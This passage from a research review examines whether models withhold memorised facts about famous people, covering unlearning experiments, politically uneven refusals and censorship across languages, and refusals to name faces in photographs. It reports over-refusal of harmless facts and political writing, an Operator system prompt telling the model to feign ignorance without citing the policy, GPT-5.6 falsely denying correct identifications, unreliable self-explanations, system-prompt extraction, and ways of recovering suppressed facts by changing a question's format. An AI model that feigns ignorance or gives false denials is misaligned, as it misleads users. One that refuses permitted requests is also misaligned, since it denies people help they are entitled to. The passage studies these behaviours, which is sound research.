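retain score = accuracy after / accuracy before, for everyone else

The table gives both scores as percentages. The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions about other people.

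| Training | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", no penalty | 96.5 | 3.2 |
| Refusal by name, no penalty | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| "I don't know", with penalty | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| Refusal by name, with penalty | 93.7 | 67.8 |

Without the penalty, both methods left the model unable to answer questions about anyone, so naming the person in the refusal is not enough to teach a model whom to protect. With the penalty, refusals that named the person were more selective, but the model still lost about a third of its correct answers about people it should still have discussed. A different penalty, which trained the model on correct answers about other people, raised the retain score to 76.3 and lowered the forget score to 81.1.

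These results count against a strong version of the claim that memory overrides training. The model had memorised a lot about all of these people, yet brief training still removed most of its correct answers about the people chosen for it. A weaker version could still be true, because the averages may hide some very famous people about whom the model kept answering. Researchers could test this by training the model on the same number of refusal examples for each person and plotting the forget score against page views. If memory overrides training, the score should be lower for more famous people.

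The method also treats harmful and harmless facts alike. A model trained this way refuses to give Hammond's nationality as readily as it would his home address. Many of its refusals would be over-refusals under a rule like OpenAI's. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave more selective protection to later work.

### What remained after "forgetting" a celebrity

A low score on direct questions shows that facts are suppressed, but not that they are erased. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for remaining knowledge by testing the same facts in several ways. They chose 200 of the world's most famous people, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and kept only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. For the main experiment, they made the chat version of the model forget one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people.

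They compared several methods. One merely instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, which leaves the weights untouched. Another, rejection tuning, trains it to reply that it does not know. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, lowering the probability of text about the person. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, this can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation avoids some of the damage by minimising

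(2/β) × log[1 + (P_new / P_old)^β],

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the changed and the original model give to the text, and β is a constant. As P_new falls, the expression approaches zero and the pressure on the model fades.

Jin and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct wording they contained. Lower scores mean more forgetting in the first three columns and more harm in the last.

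| Method | Direct questions | Altered questions | Fill in the blank | Questions about related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Instruction only | 1.9 | 10.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 | 45.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 73.6 |

The instruction gave the lowest score on direct questions, although it cannot have erased any facts. A model that stops answering may therefore still have all the facts it memorised.

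Rejection tuning is the method most like safety training, since both use examples of declining to answer. It cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, even for some of the most famous people. But the model still scored 72.7 when it had to complete a sentence from the person's Wikipedia page. It had learned to decline questions but could still supply most of the facts in another format. It also predicted passages about the person as well as before.

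The altered questions included synonyms, other languages, role play and added background. Multiple-choice questions and reversed questions, which describe the person and ask for the name, were among the more effective at recovering facts. Adding an instruction to answer, or an encouraging phrase at the end, also worked well. Even so, rejection tuning withstood the altered questions better than any other method that changed Llama 3's weights, scoring 22.8. Rewording a question is therefore a less reliable way to recover a suppressed fact than changing the task.

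Rejection tuning hardly worked on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, lowering its score on direct questions only from 47.4 to 46.6. The instruction alone lowered it to 34.6, negative preference optimisation to 16.9 and gradient ascent to 14.3. How well a model learns to withhold facts about celebrities can therefore depend on the model and the method as much as on who the celebrities are.

### Damage to facts about others

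Jin and colleagues measured collateral harm by asking about facts closely related to each person. For example, a model made to forget the novelist Stephen King should lose the fact that he wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. After rejection tuning, the score on these related questions fell from 85.3 to 45.6. When the same model filled in blanks about related facts, its score fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. Much of the apparent damage was therefore suppression again, because the model still had most of the facts but had become less likely to give them when asked directly.

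The other methods caused a different kind of harm. After gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, models tended to give wrong answers about the person instead of declining. Another method trained the model to prefer invented descriptions, and the model's score on a general trivia test fell from 53.5 to 25.8. If the person is real, replacing a true fact with an invented one may be worse than leaving the fact alone.

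Making a model forget many people at once was even harder. With gradient ascent, Llama 3 began to break down at 30 people. Rejection tuning stayed stable up to 50 people, the most that Jin and colleagues tried, and had little effect on related facts. Developers who want a model not to answer questions about a long list of people may therefore find it easier to suppress the facts than to erase them.

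Jin and colleagues also found that retraining only the earliest layers made the model forget more effectively, without affecting related facts. They suggest that this may distort the meaning of keywords connected with the person, or that early layers store more of the facts. The first explanation fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that early layers assemble the parts of a name. A model that no longer recognises the name would appear to have forgotten the person, though it might still store all the facts about them.

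### How to tell when a fact has really gone

Researchers often use "unlearning" for both suppression and erasure. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) aims to remove all knowledge of a person, such as the actor Jackie Chan, but describes success as the model giving uncertain or empty answers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels, in which a model stops stating a fact, holds it more weakly, or truly forgets it. True forgetting would have to withstand attempts to recover the fact by someone with full access to the weights, and the survey describes it as an open challenge.

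One way to tell the levels apart is to retrain the model a little and see whether the fact returns. *RepSelect* (2026) applies this test to ten of the celebrities in RWKU. The researchers make a model forget all ten together, retrain it on a random half of the passages they used to make it forget, and check whether it can again complete sentences about those people. A quick recovery would point to suppression. But some of the tested facts may appear in the retraining passages, so the model could be learning them anew. Retraining on unrelated text, as Zhang and Mireshghallah did with factual questions, would be a cleaner test.

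A model may also work out a fact that it can no longer recall. Suppose training has removed a senator's year of birth, but the model can still recall that she turned 40 in the year of her first election and that the election was in 1998. It can then calculate 1958. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the chains of facts that lead to the target and finds a minimal set of links to cut, which breaks every chain but preserves unrelated knowledge. This removes the fact more thoroughly than deleting the target alone. It is likely to be hardest for famous people, because a model has usually memorised many other facts about them that it can use to reconstruct the missing one.

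## Political figures: refusals about well-known people

Some chat models decline to say who a head of state is, and they do so more often in certain languages and about politicians from certain countries. A model can therefore refuse a question even when it has a strong memory of the answer. Politicians are the hardest case for the view that fame leads to an answer, because few names appear in training text as often as those of presidents and prime ministers. Most questions about them also concern public acts, and privacy rules like OpenAI's permit such questions.

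### Early studies of ChatGPT and Bard

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to predict from the wording of a prompt whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They labelled its responses to 1,706 prompts by hand and used the labels to train a classifier, which recognised refusals with 96% accuracy. They then used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 questions from Quora, where users sometimes post questions meant to shock or offend. With these labels they trained further classifiers that were given only the questions. One of these assigned each word a weight that the researchers could inspect, and "trump" was among the strongest predictors of refusal, along with "stupid" and names of groups such as "muslims".

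This does not mean that ChatGPT avoided Donald Trump, because controversial people may attract questions that a model would refuse about anyone, as Reuter and Schulze point out. They also defined refusal broadly. Of the 646 hand-labelled refusals, only 346 were outright. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 61 it contradicted something the user had assumed, which may be the most accurate reply to a loaded question.

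Reuter and Schulze separated the effect of a name from the effect of the question by keeping the question the same and changing only the name. Their 700 prompts were about American political figures and included requests for a poem praising or criticising each one. Changing the name was sometimes enough to turn compliance into refusal. But writing a poem in praise of a politician depends more on what the model will endorse than on what it has memorised.

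*The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, answered questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin's government, the Russian opposition, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when the information was available through Google Search. Its refusals largely matched censorship guidelines issued by the Russian authorities, according to leaks related to the Russian company Yandex. The match doesn't show that Google was following those guidelines, since a cautious company might avoid the same topics for its own reasons.

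These refusals are very unlikely to come from ignorance, because Putin's name must be among the most common in any collection of Russian text. A broad block on a topic is more plausible. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, Bard wouldn't even answer the question "where is Israel?", according to VentureBeat's *Google Bard AI appears to be censoring Israel-Palestine prompt responses*.

Bard withheld information about one famous politician, and it was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer false claims, but they made them more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English.

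### One request about 2,371 people

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), the Ghent University researchers who counted different kinds of refusal separately, used the same question for everyone in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analysed responses to "Tell me about" followed by the name of a politician, diplomat, activist, political scientist or military figure. All 2,371 people have a Wikipedia article in each of the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Fourteen models responded in whichever of these languages they support, giving 156,486 responses.

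A separate language model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Even for people with articles in six languages, 8.8% of responses were mismatches, which the researchers count as fabrications, and only 3.3% were refusals. The share of responses containing some false detail is probably higher than 8.8%, because the researchers told the judge model to check only whether the two texts were vaguely about the same person and to ignore differences in years and places.

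The judge also counted some replies as refusals when they hardly qualified. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that there were two prominent men of that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. Another prompt misspelt Clara Petacci's surname as "Petei", and Mistral replied that it could rely only on its training data. It may not have recognised the name.

Noels and colleagues sorted the refusals into three kinds. In an error refusal, the software returns a moderation error instead of an answer. A canned refusal repeats the same text word for word for different people. All other refusals count as generated. The researchers assume that external filters cause the first two kinds and that post-training causes the third. The sorting is imperfect because messages from a filter that varies its wording slightly would count as generated.

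The refusal rates for each model and language show where the refusals came from. About half were errors or canned texts, so safety training probably did not produce them. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, gave 9% of the responses but about 56% of the refusals. The other twelve models refused 1.6% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of requests that selected models refused, by the public figure's place of birth. The results for Google's model are with its default safety filters on.

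| Model | Russia | China | United States | Other developed countries | Other Asia | Africa | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | 38.1 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| YandexGPT | 30.5 | 21.1 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemini, default filters | 1.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen | 3.4 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
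| Wenxiaoyan | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Several developers' models refused requests about people from the developer's own country most often. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, was among the exceptions and refused no requests about people born in China.

### Russian models

GigaChat, developed by the Russian bank Sber, refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% of requests about the same people in English. For at least about 616 people, it attempted an answer in English but refused in Russian. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because a Russian company's model should know most in Russian. Almost all of GigaChat's refusals were canned texts, which suggests an external filter that is stricter in Russian.

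The filter can't have protected only Russian politicians, because GigaChat also refused 28.8% of requests about people born in Africa. Other evidence suggests that such restrictions block whole topics, including answers that the government would like. In 2024 Russia's human rights chief complained that chatbots were evading questions about the war in Ukraine and the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

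YandexGPT gave both canned and generated refusals, so the table separates the two. It lists places of birth in order of their generated refusal rate.

| Place of birth | Canned refusals (%) | Generated refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| Russia | 23.4 | 7.2 |
| China | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Other developed countries | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Other Asia | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Africa | 14.7 | 11.8 |
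| Latin America | 2.7 | 14.0 |

Canned refusals were most common for people born in Russia, as one would expect of a political filter. Generated refusals were most common for Latin Americans and rarest for Americans and Russians, the people a Russian model is most likely to have information about. That pattern looks more like missing information than political filtering. Noels and colleagues read the responses and found that some generated refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person.

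The results by language complicate this reading, because YandexGPT gave generated refusals to 23.0% of requests in Russian, but to no more than 6.7% in any other language. Yandex may have trained the model to admit ignorance mainly in Russian, leaving it to guess in other languages. Alternatively, some of the Russian refusals may be stock messages with small variations. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and gave a link to Yandex's search page.

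Tests of Yandex's assistant, Alice, suggest how a filter can act after the model has answered. A writer for the Kyiv Independent asked six AI models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice refused six of the seven questions in English and endorsed Russian propaganda in six of its seven answers in Russian. In a screen recording, Alice correctly stated that Russian forces were responsible for the crimes in Bucha, then replaced this answer seconds later. According to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica, the replacement text said that Alice may be mistaken on some topics and that it's better to stay silent. This suggests uncertainty, although Alice had just answered correctly. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

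### DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini

The figures for Chinese models are based on few people, since only 57 of the 2,371 were born in China. Each model that supports all six languages gave 342 responses about them. DeepSeek refused 20 of these and Qwen 23. At the rates for people born elsewhere, DeepSeek would have refused only a few and Qwen about a dozen.

About 11 of DeepSeek's 20 refusals were error messages, which it almost never produced for anyone else, and the model generated the rest. One refusal was about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The full response was that DeepSeek could not answer the question and that it was a helpful and harmless assistant.

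Qwen generated all its refusals itself, and it refused far more often in Arabic (11.1%) than in English (0.4%). Chinese politics is no more sensitive in Arabic, so the more likely cause is that Qwen recognises fewer names in Arabic script. Similarly, multilingual models in Brzezinka's study showed little recognition of who was famous in Poland. Mistral, a French model, also refused most often in Arabic.

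Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, at 2.6% and 3.6%, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% in English. The training text may be responsible. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese characters, which are used on the mainland, but not when asked in traditional ones. So state censorship can affect a model even if its developer never intended to censor anything.

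Gemini's higher refusal rate for Western politicians came almost entirely from error messages. With default filters, it refused 8.0% of requests about people born in the United States. Error messages accounted for 7.7 percentage points of this and refusals generated by the model for only 0.3, so the model itself almost never refused to describe them. With the optional filters off, the refusal rate was 0.7%, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because they came from different versions of Gemini.

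### Facts left out of an answer

Noels and colleagues looked for omitted accusations and achievements by having a language model check every description against three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and international crimes such as genocide, corruption and terrorism. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description of a person mentioned the same point, the researchers expected every model to mention it. For example, if enough models mentioned the accusation of genocide when describing Joseph Stalin, leaving it out would count as an omission.

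In English, enough models agreed on at least one criminal accusation against 641 people. GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 23.4% of the 47 people born in Russia, compared with 9.0% of the 310 from other developed countries. YandexGPT did so for only one of the 47, despite its many refusals about Russians. This figure may be misleading, because the test covers only people whom a model agreed to discuss. If YandexGPT refused to discuss the most sensitive Russian figures, the test could not record any omissions about them.

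Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, never refused to discuss people born in China, but it omitted an agreed accusation for three of the nine to whom the test applied. This is weak evidence that it leaves things out where other models refuse, because three people are very few and it also had omissions for 28.1% of the Africans.

Answer length may explain much of this. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had some of the highest omission rates and also wrote the shortest answers. Claude's answers were on average about a third as long as DeepSeek's. The researchers did not control for length, so they can't tell whether a model avoided an accusation or left it out only because its answer was short.

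Because the test uses agreement between models in place of the truth, if a quarter of the models leave out the same crime, the rest no longer reach the 80% threshold and none of the omissions counts. Only 9 of the 57 people born in China (16%) had an agreed accusation, compared with 102 of the 408 from the rest of Asia (25%). The threshold may therefore hide the omissions that most models share. Most of the models were Western, so the test may also treat a difference in emphasis by a Chinese or Russian model as an omission.

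### Election restrictions

Google deliberately limited what Gemini said about politicians in 2024, a year with many national elections. The company said it was restricting election-related queries "out of an abundance of caution". According to The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024), the restriction covered candidates and political parties in countries voting that year. 9to5Google reported that the restriction applied worldwide and that Gemini referred users to Google Search, although Google said it did not block every election-related question.

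The restriction went beyond voting. Fox Business reported in *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* that, after the July 2024 attempt, Gemini responded to a news outlet that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now". Urman and Makhortykh also found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

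A rule like this could make refusals more likely for famous people. To block questions about political figures, the software must recognise that a name belongs to a politician, which is presumably easier for a president than for a town councillor. It might therefore block the president's biography but allow the councillor's. The override account predicts the opposite, although memory may have had no influence on either outcome.

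Google kept restrictions in place after the elections. All Global News' *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions*, based on a TechCrunch report, says that Gemini hesitates to name the serving president and vice-president of the United States. Google's known restrictions are the more likely cause, but a model trained before an election could also hesitate because it cannot have memorised who won. Questions about who holds an office now are therefore a poor test of whether a model withholds memorised facts, and asking for the person's date of birth would be a better one.

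### Chinese models on Chinese politics

A model can answer a request for a biography without mentioning anything sensitive. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked more pointed questions. They drew 145 topics from censored social media events, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and asked nine models each question 100 times. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

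When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about six times as often as it did for Chinese-born figures in the Ghent study. The two studies tested different versions of DeepSeek, but the choice of questions probably explains most of the difference.

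Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies restrict their models to comply with government rules, which since August 2023 have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They also considered another explanation, that the models lack the facts. Decades of censorship have removed much political information from Chinese websites, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text might never have learned it.

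They tested this in two ways. First, they compared refusals in Chinese and English. Every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This makes it less likely that the language of the question explains the gap. But it doesn't rule out missing knowledge, because a model that has never learned about a dissident can't describe him in English either.

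Second, the researchers looked at 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and foreign models. General differences in ability or market would have affected these topics too. But the researchers chose the topics partly because Baidu's search engine returned information about them. Chinese training data probably covers them better than the more sensitive ones, so missing knowledge could also explain the smaller gap.

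The timing of the models' releases gives some support to regulation as the explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their observational study does not establish a cause.

The false answers raise the same difficulty. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Another reply said there was no official information in China showing that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Pan and Xu count completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship because such answers withhold correct information. Noels and colleagues don't count fabrications as refusals because they think a developer is unlikely to train a model to make things up.

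It is better not to assume in advance that safety training explains both replies. The reply about Wei reads like a trained evasion, since it refers to official information and the duty to obey the law. The reply about Liu could come from a model that had learned too little about him and guessed. If so, censorship would have worked by keeping facts out of pre-training, and safety training would have had no memorised fact to suppress.

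### Criticising a president or a king in 2026

External filters make many of these results hard to interpret, so an audit that disabled them is especially useful. It was done for the Oversight Board, which reviews how Meta moderates its social media platforms. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, through the interfaces that programmers use, with questions about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States) do not.

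The models refused 34% of requests for a critical flyer or poem about the restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for the others. This gap varied greatly between models. The researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to them.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions (%) | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
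| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

Google makes both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only one of them had a gap, so the country where a company is based can't be the whole explanation. The gap also didn't appear for every kind of request. When the researchers asked for opinions about leaders and governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

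Fame did little to prevent refusals. The researchers sent each model five requests for a protest flyer about each leader. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five about Gabriel Boric, a recent president of Chile, but only two about Xi Jinping, who is far better known. Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five about Boric and none about Xi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five about both Donald Trump and King Charles III, but none about Xi, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. These refusals very probably came from the models themselves, since the researchers had disabled the additional content filters and received no moderation errors.

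The models' explanations for their refusals were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, saying it did not produce such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it did not object to flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board warns against treating these explanations as the actual causes of refusals, and says it can't tell whether the differences in treatment come from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

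Taiwan fits poorly with the link between refusal rates and restrictive laws. Taiwan protects political speech, but the refusal rate for Taiwan was the fifth highest of the ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five requests for a flyer about its president, Lai Ching-te. A model may have learned that certain subjects are contentious without learning anything about the law.

None of these requests was for a fact, and a model can have memorised Xi's career in detail and still decline to write a protest flyer about him. In one of the audit's examples, Llama 4 Maverick was asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, and it described the party's suppression of dissent and its human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet. So it could recall material for a flyer, even though it refused to write one about Xi.

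The clearest change since 2023 is that Western models refuse less. In the Ghent study, GPT-4o declined only 0.4% of requests in English to describe a political figure. By 2026, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a protest flyer about Trump on every attempt in the audit, which tested the model rather than the Gemini app and so can't show whether the app's restrictions remain. Western models still refuse some tasks and requests about some countries' leaders, and Chinese and Russian models add restrictions of their own.

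### Reading a refusal about a head of state

For a head of state, one of the unknowns in a refusal rate almost disappears. Any large model knows basic facts such as the office Putin holds, so P(known) is close to 1, and the formula for the refusal rate reduces to

r ≈ P(withheld | known).

If a model refuses to give a fact about a well-known person, we can be fairly confident that it had memorised the fact and something blocked the answer. Bard's refusals about Putin are therefore better evidence of blocking than Qwen's refusals in Arabic about less famous politicians. This inference holds only for basic facts that are older than the training data, and only in a language the model handles well.

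Such a refusal disproves the strong claim that fame always produces an answer, but it doesn't show whether safety training or a filter caused it. With GigaChat and Gemini, a filter is the more likely cause, and the model might have answered without it. Only a refusal that persists with the filters off, or in a copy of the model that researchers run themselves, is evidence about the effect of training.

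Refusals about well-known people also don't disprove the weaker claim that stronger memories are harder to suppress. Developers and governments worry most about what a model says about the most powerful people, so the strictest rules may cover the people the model remembers best. If a model refuses to discuss a president but describes a deputy minister, the reason may be a stricter rule for presidents.

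The Ghent researchers have published their data, so anyone could rank the 2,371 people by Wikipedia page views and plot canned and generated refusals separately for each model and country of birth. If generated refusals mostly reflect a lack of memorised facts, they should become rarer as people become more famous. If canned refusals come from political filters, they should not become rarer with fame, and may become more common. Testing the override account would also require checking which facts the model has memorised about each person it refuses to discuss.

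## Naming famous people in photographs

A chat model that readily writes Barack Obama's biography may decline to name him in a photograph, even though he is equally famous in both cases. Some developers have a stricter rule for when a user uploads a photograph and asks for the person's name instead of supplying it, and that rule makes no exception for public figures. If strong memories override safety training, we would expect models to name the most famous faces despite the rule.

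To name someone in a photograph, a model must also have memorised the link between their face and their name. It can learn this link from pictures alongside text, such as captioned news photographs. It may know a great deal about someone without having learned what they look like.

### Six models and four pictures

In July 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf sent four pictures to six models through their programming interfaces. He told each model to name every notable person in the picture, from left to right, and to write nothing else. One picture showed Obama during the 2008 presidential campaign, and another showed Mark Zuckerberg with his wife, Priscilla Chan. A third was a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, with four actors in costume. The fourth was a control, a picture of Woolf himself, who isn't famous.

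| Model | Obama | Woolf | Chan and Zuckerberg | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene | Described him | Said it could not identify them | Named the film but not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Named him | No notable people | Named both | Named all four |
| Llama 4 Scout | Named him | No notable people | Named both in the wrong order | Mostly the cast of an older film |
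| Mistral Small 3.2 | Named him | Said it can't identify people | Mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg | Five wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Named him | No notable people | Named both | Named the characters |

Four models named Obama, so the picture was not especially difficult. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not name him or anyone else.

The control picture had been Woolf's profile picture since 2018 and comes up in image searches for his name. Gemini, Llama and Qwen found nobody notable in it, which suggests that they don't put a famous name to every face. Mistral had identified Obama, but for this picture it replied that it couldn't identify people in images, probably because it had no name to give for Woolf.

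Four pictures are too few to estimate how often a model declines, but they help narrow down the causes. Anthropic's *System Prompts* states that the instructions it publishes for its Claude apps do not apply to the programming interface, so those instructions can't explain Claude's response. An external filter is also unlikely, because Claude described the scene instead of returning an error or a fixed message. The most plausible cause of Claude's response is therefore training. GPT-4.1's short apologies could have come from either training or a filter.

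### How OpenAI taught GPT-4V to decline

OpenAI adopted its restriction when it first released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal had said the technology could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company held the feature back partly because some jurisdictions require consent for using biometric data. It was also concerned about mistakes. Agarwal warned that the model might correctly recognise someone as a chief executive but give the wrong name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

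OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the resulting rule. The model should refuse to say who is in a picture or whether two pictures show the same person. OpenAI tested the model on public collections of celebrity faces, pictures of members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0%.

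OpenAI measured accuracy by having the model choose the right answer from five options, so a model that recognised nobody but always guessed would score about 20%. The score of zero therefore reflects the model declining to answer, regardless of what it had memorised. OpenAI had separately measured how well the model could name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture.

Training therefore suppressed the names of celebrities and politicians as well as those of employees. It failed in less than 2% of cases. If the override account is right, most of these failures should involve the most famous people, but OpenAI did not report whether they did.

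### Developers' rules since then

Anthropic still has a blanket rule, with no exception for public figures. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to using images with Claude, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". In an earlier prompt for the Claude apps, quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind". If the user said who was in the picture, Claude could discuss that person but could not confirm that the picture showed them. Anthropic therefore intends Claude to answer questions about Obama's biography but not to name him from a photograph.

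Amazon has a similar rule. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* states that Amazon's Nova models do not support naming people in images, documents or videos and will refuse to do it. Like Anthropic's wording, this describes both an inability and a refusal, so readers can't tell from it whether the models have learned the faces.

In January 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, had instructions not to name real people in images, "even if they are famous". If it recognised someone, it was to say that it didn't know who they were, without mentioning the policy. It was also not to say that someone looked well known. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt containing these instructions, and Willison (2025) published the section on images in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

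Tests of newer models show large differences between developers. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one. They then showed models each face separately, without the rest of the scene, and asked whether it was the named person. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash told the two faces apart for 81 of 119 people, compared with 55 for Kimi-K3 and 47 for Qwen3.6-27B, both open models.

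OpenAI's GPT-5.6 denied that the original face belonged to the named person in 112 of the 119 cases. Bao and colleagues interpret these denials as refusals rather than failures of perception. If so, the denials are worse than feigned ignorance because they give users false information.

### Did the model recognise the face?

A model that declines to name Obama in a photograph has probably recognised him, given his fame, but the refusal doesn't prove it. A model trained to refuse every request to name a person in a picture could respond to the request alone, without using the face. GPT-4.1 and Claude declined to name Woolf as well as Obama, as they would under such a rule.

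Fame is also weaker evidence that a model can recognise someone's face than that it can state a basic fact about their career. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) counted a model as recognising a celebrity if it could name them in at least one of four AI-generated portraits. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four portraits of each, but did not name the footballer Lionel Messi in any of his. Since it named the other two, it had no general rule against naming people. It may not have learned Messi's face, or the generated portraits may not have looked enough like him.

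A model sometimes declines even when it doesn't need a memorised face. In *MMPB* (2025), researchers showed GPT-4o a labelled reference picture of a person and asked whether that person appeared in another picture, and it answered "Unknown". The label was in the conversation, so missing knowledge from pre-training can't explain this answer. Difficulty comparing the faces could, but OpenAI's 2023 rule against comparing pictures fits better. GPT-4o's output cited safety constraints and European law as the reason, but a model's explanation of its own training is poor evidence, as ChatGPT's replies about David Mayer showed.

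Woolf got better evidence by rerunning his test with the same models and pictures but different instructions. Under the new instructions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both named Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan, so they had been able to produce these names all along. GPT-4.1 answered "I don't know" about Woolf's own picture, which makes it less likely that it was guessing a famous name for everyone. With so few pictures, the test is persuasive for Obama but provides little evidence about less famous people.

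Recognition can also show up in a task that doesn't ask for a name. Bao and colleagues asked models whether photographs were real or fake. GPT-5.6 detected 17.4% of the edits that replaced a public figure with a synthetic face, but 52.6% of those that replaced the figure with another celebrity. If the model couldn't recognise celebrities, the two rates should be similar. It therefore probably recognised many of the inserted celebrities, even though it denied almost every correct identification when shown a face alone. Part of the gap may instead arise because some celebrities look out of place in a scene even to someone who doesn't know them.

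A cleaner test would be to show a model cropped faces of celebrities and comparable strangers, and measure whether it responded differently to the two groups. If a version of the model from before safety training could name the celebrities and the later version declined, the later version would very probably be withholding memorised links between faces and names because of that training.

### Names that come from the scene

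A correct name doesn't prove that a model recognised the face. If a footballer's shirt has "MESSI 10" on the back, the model can name him by reading it. Captions, name badges and places on a podium can also supply a name. The composition of a famous photograph can too, even if the photograph contains no text.

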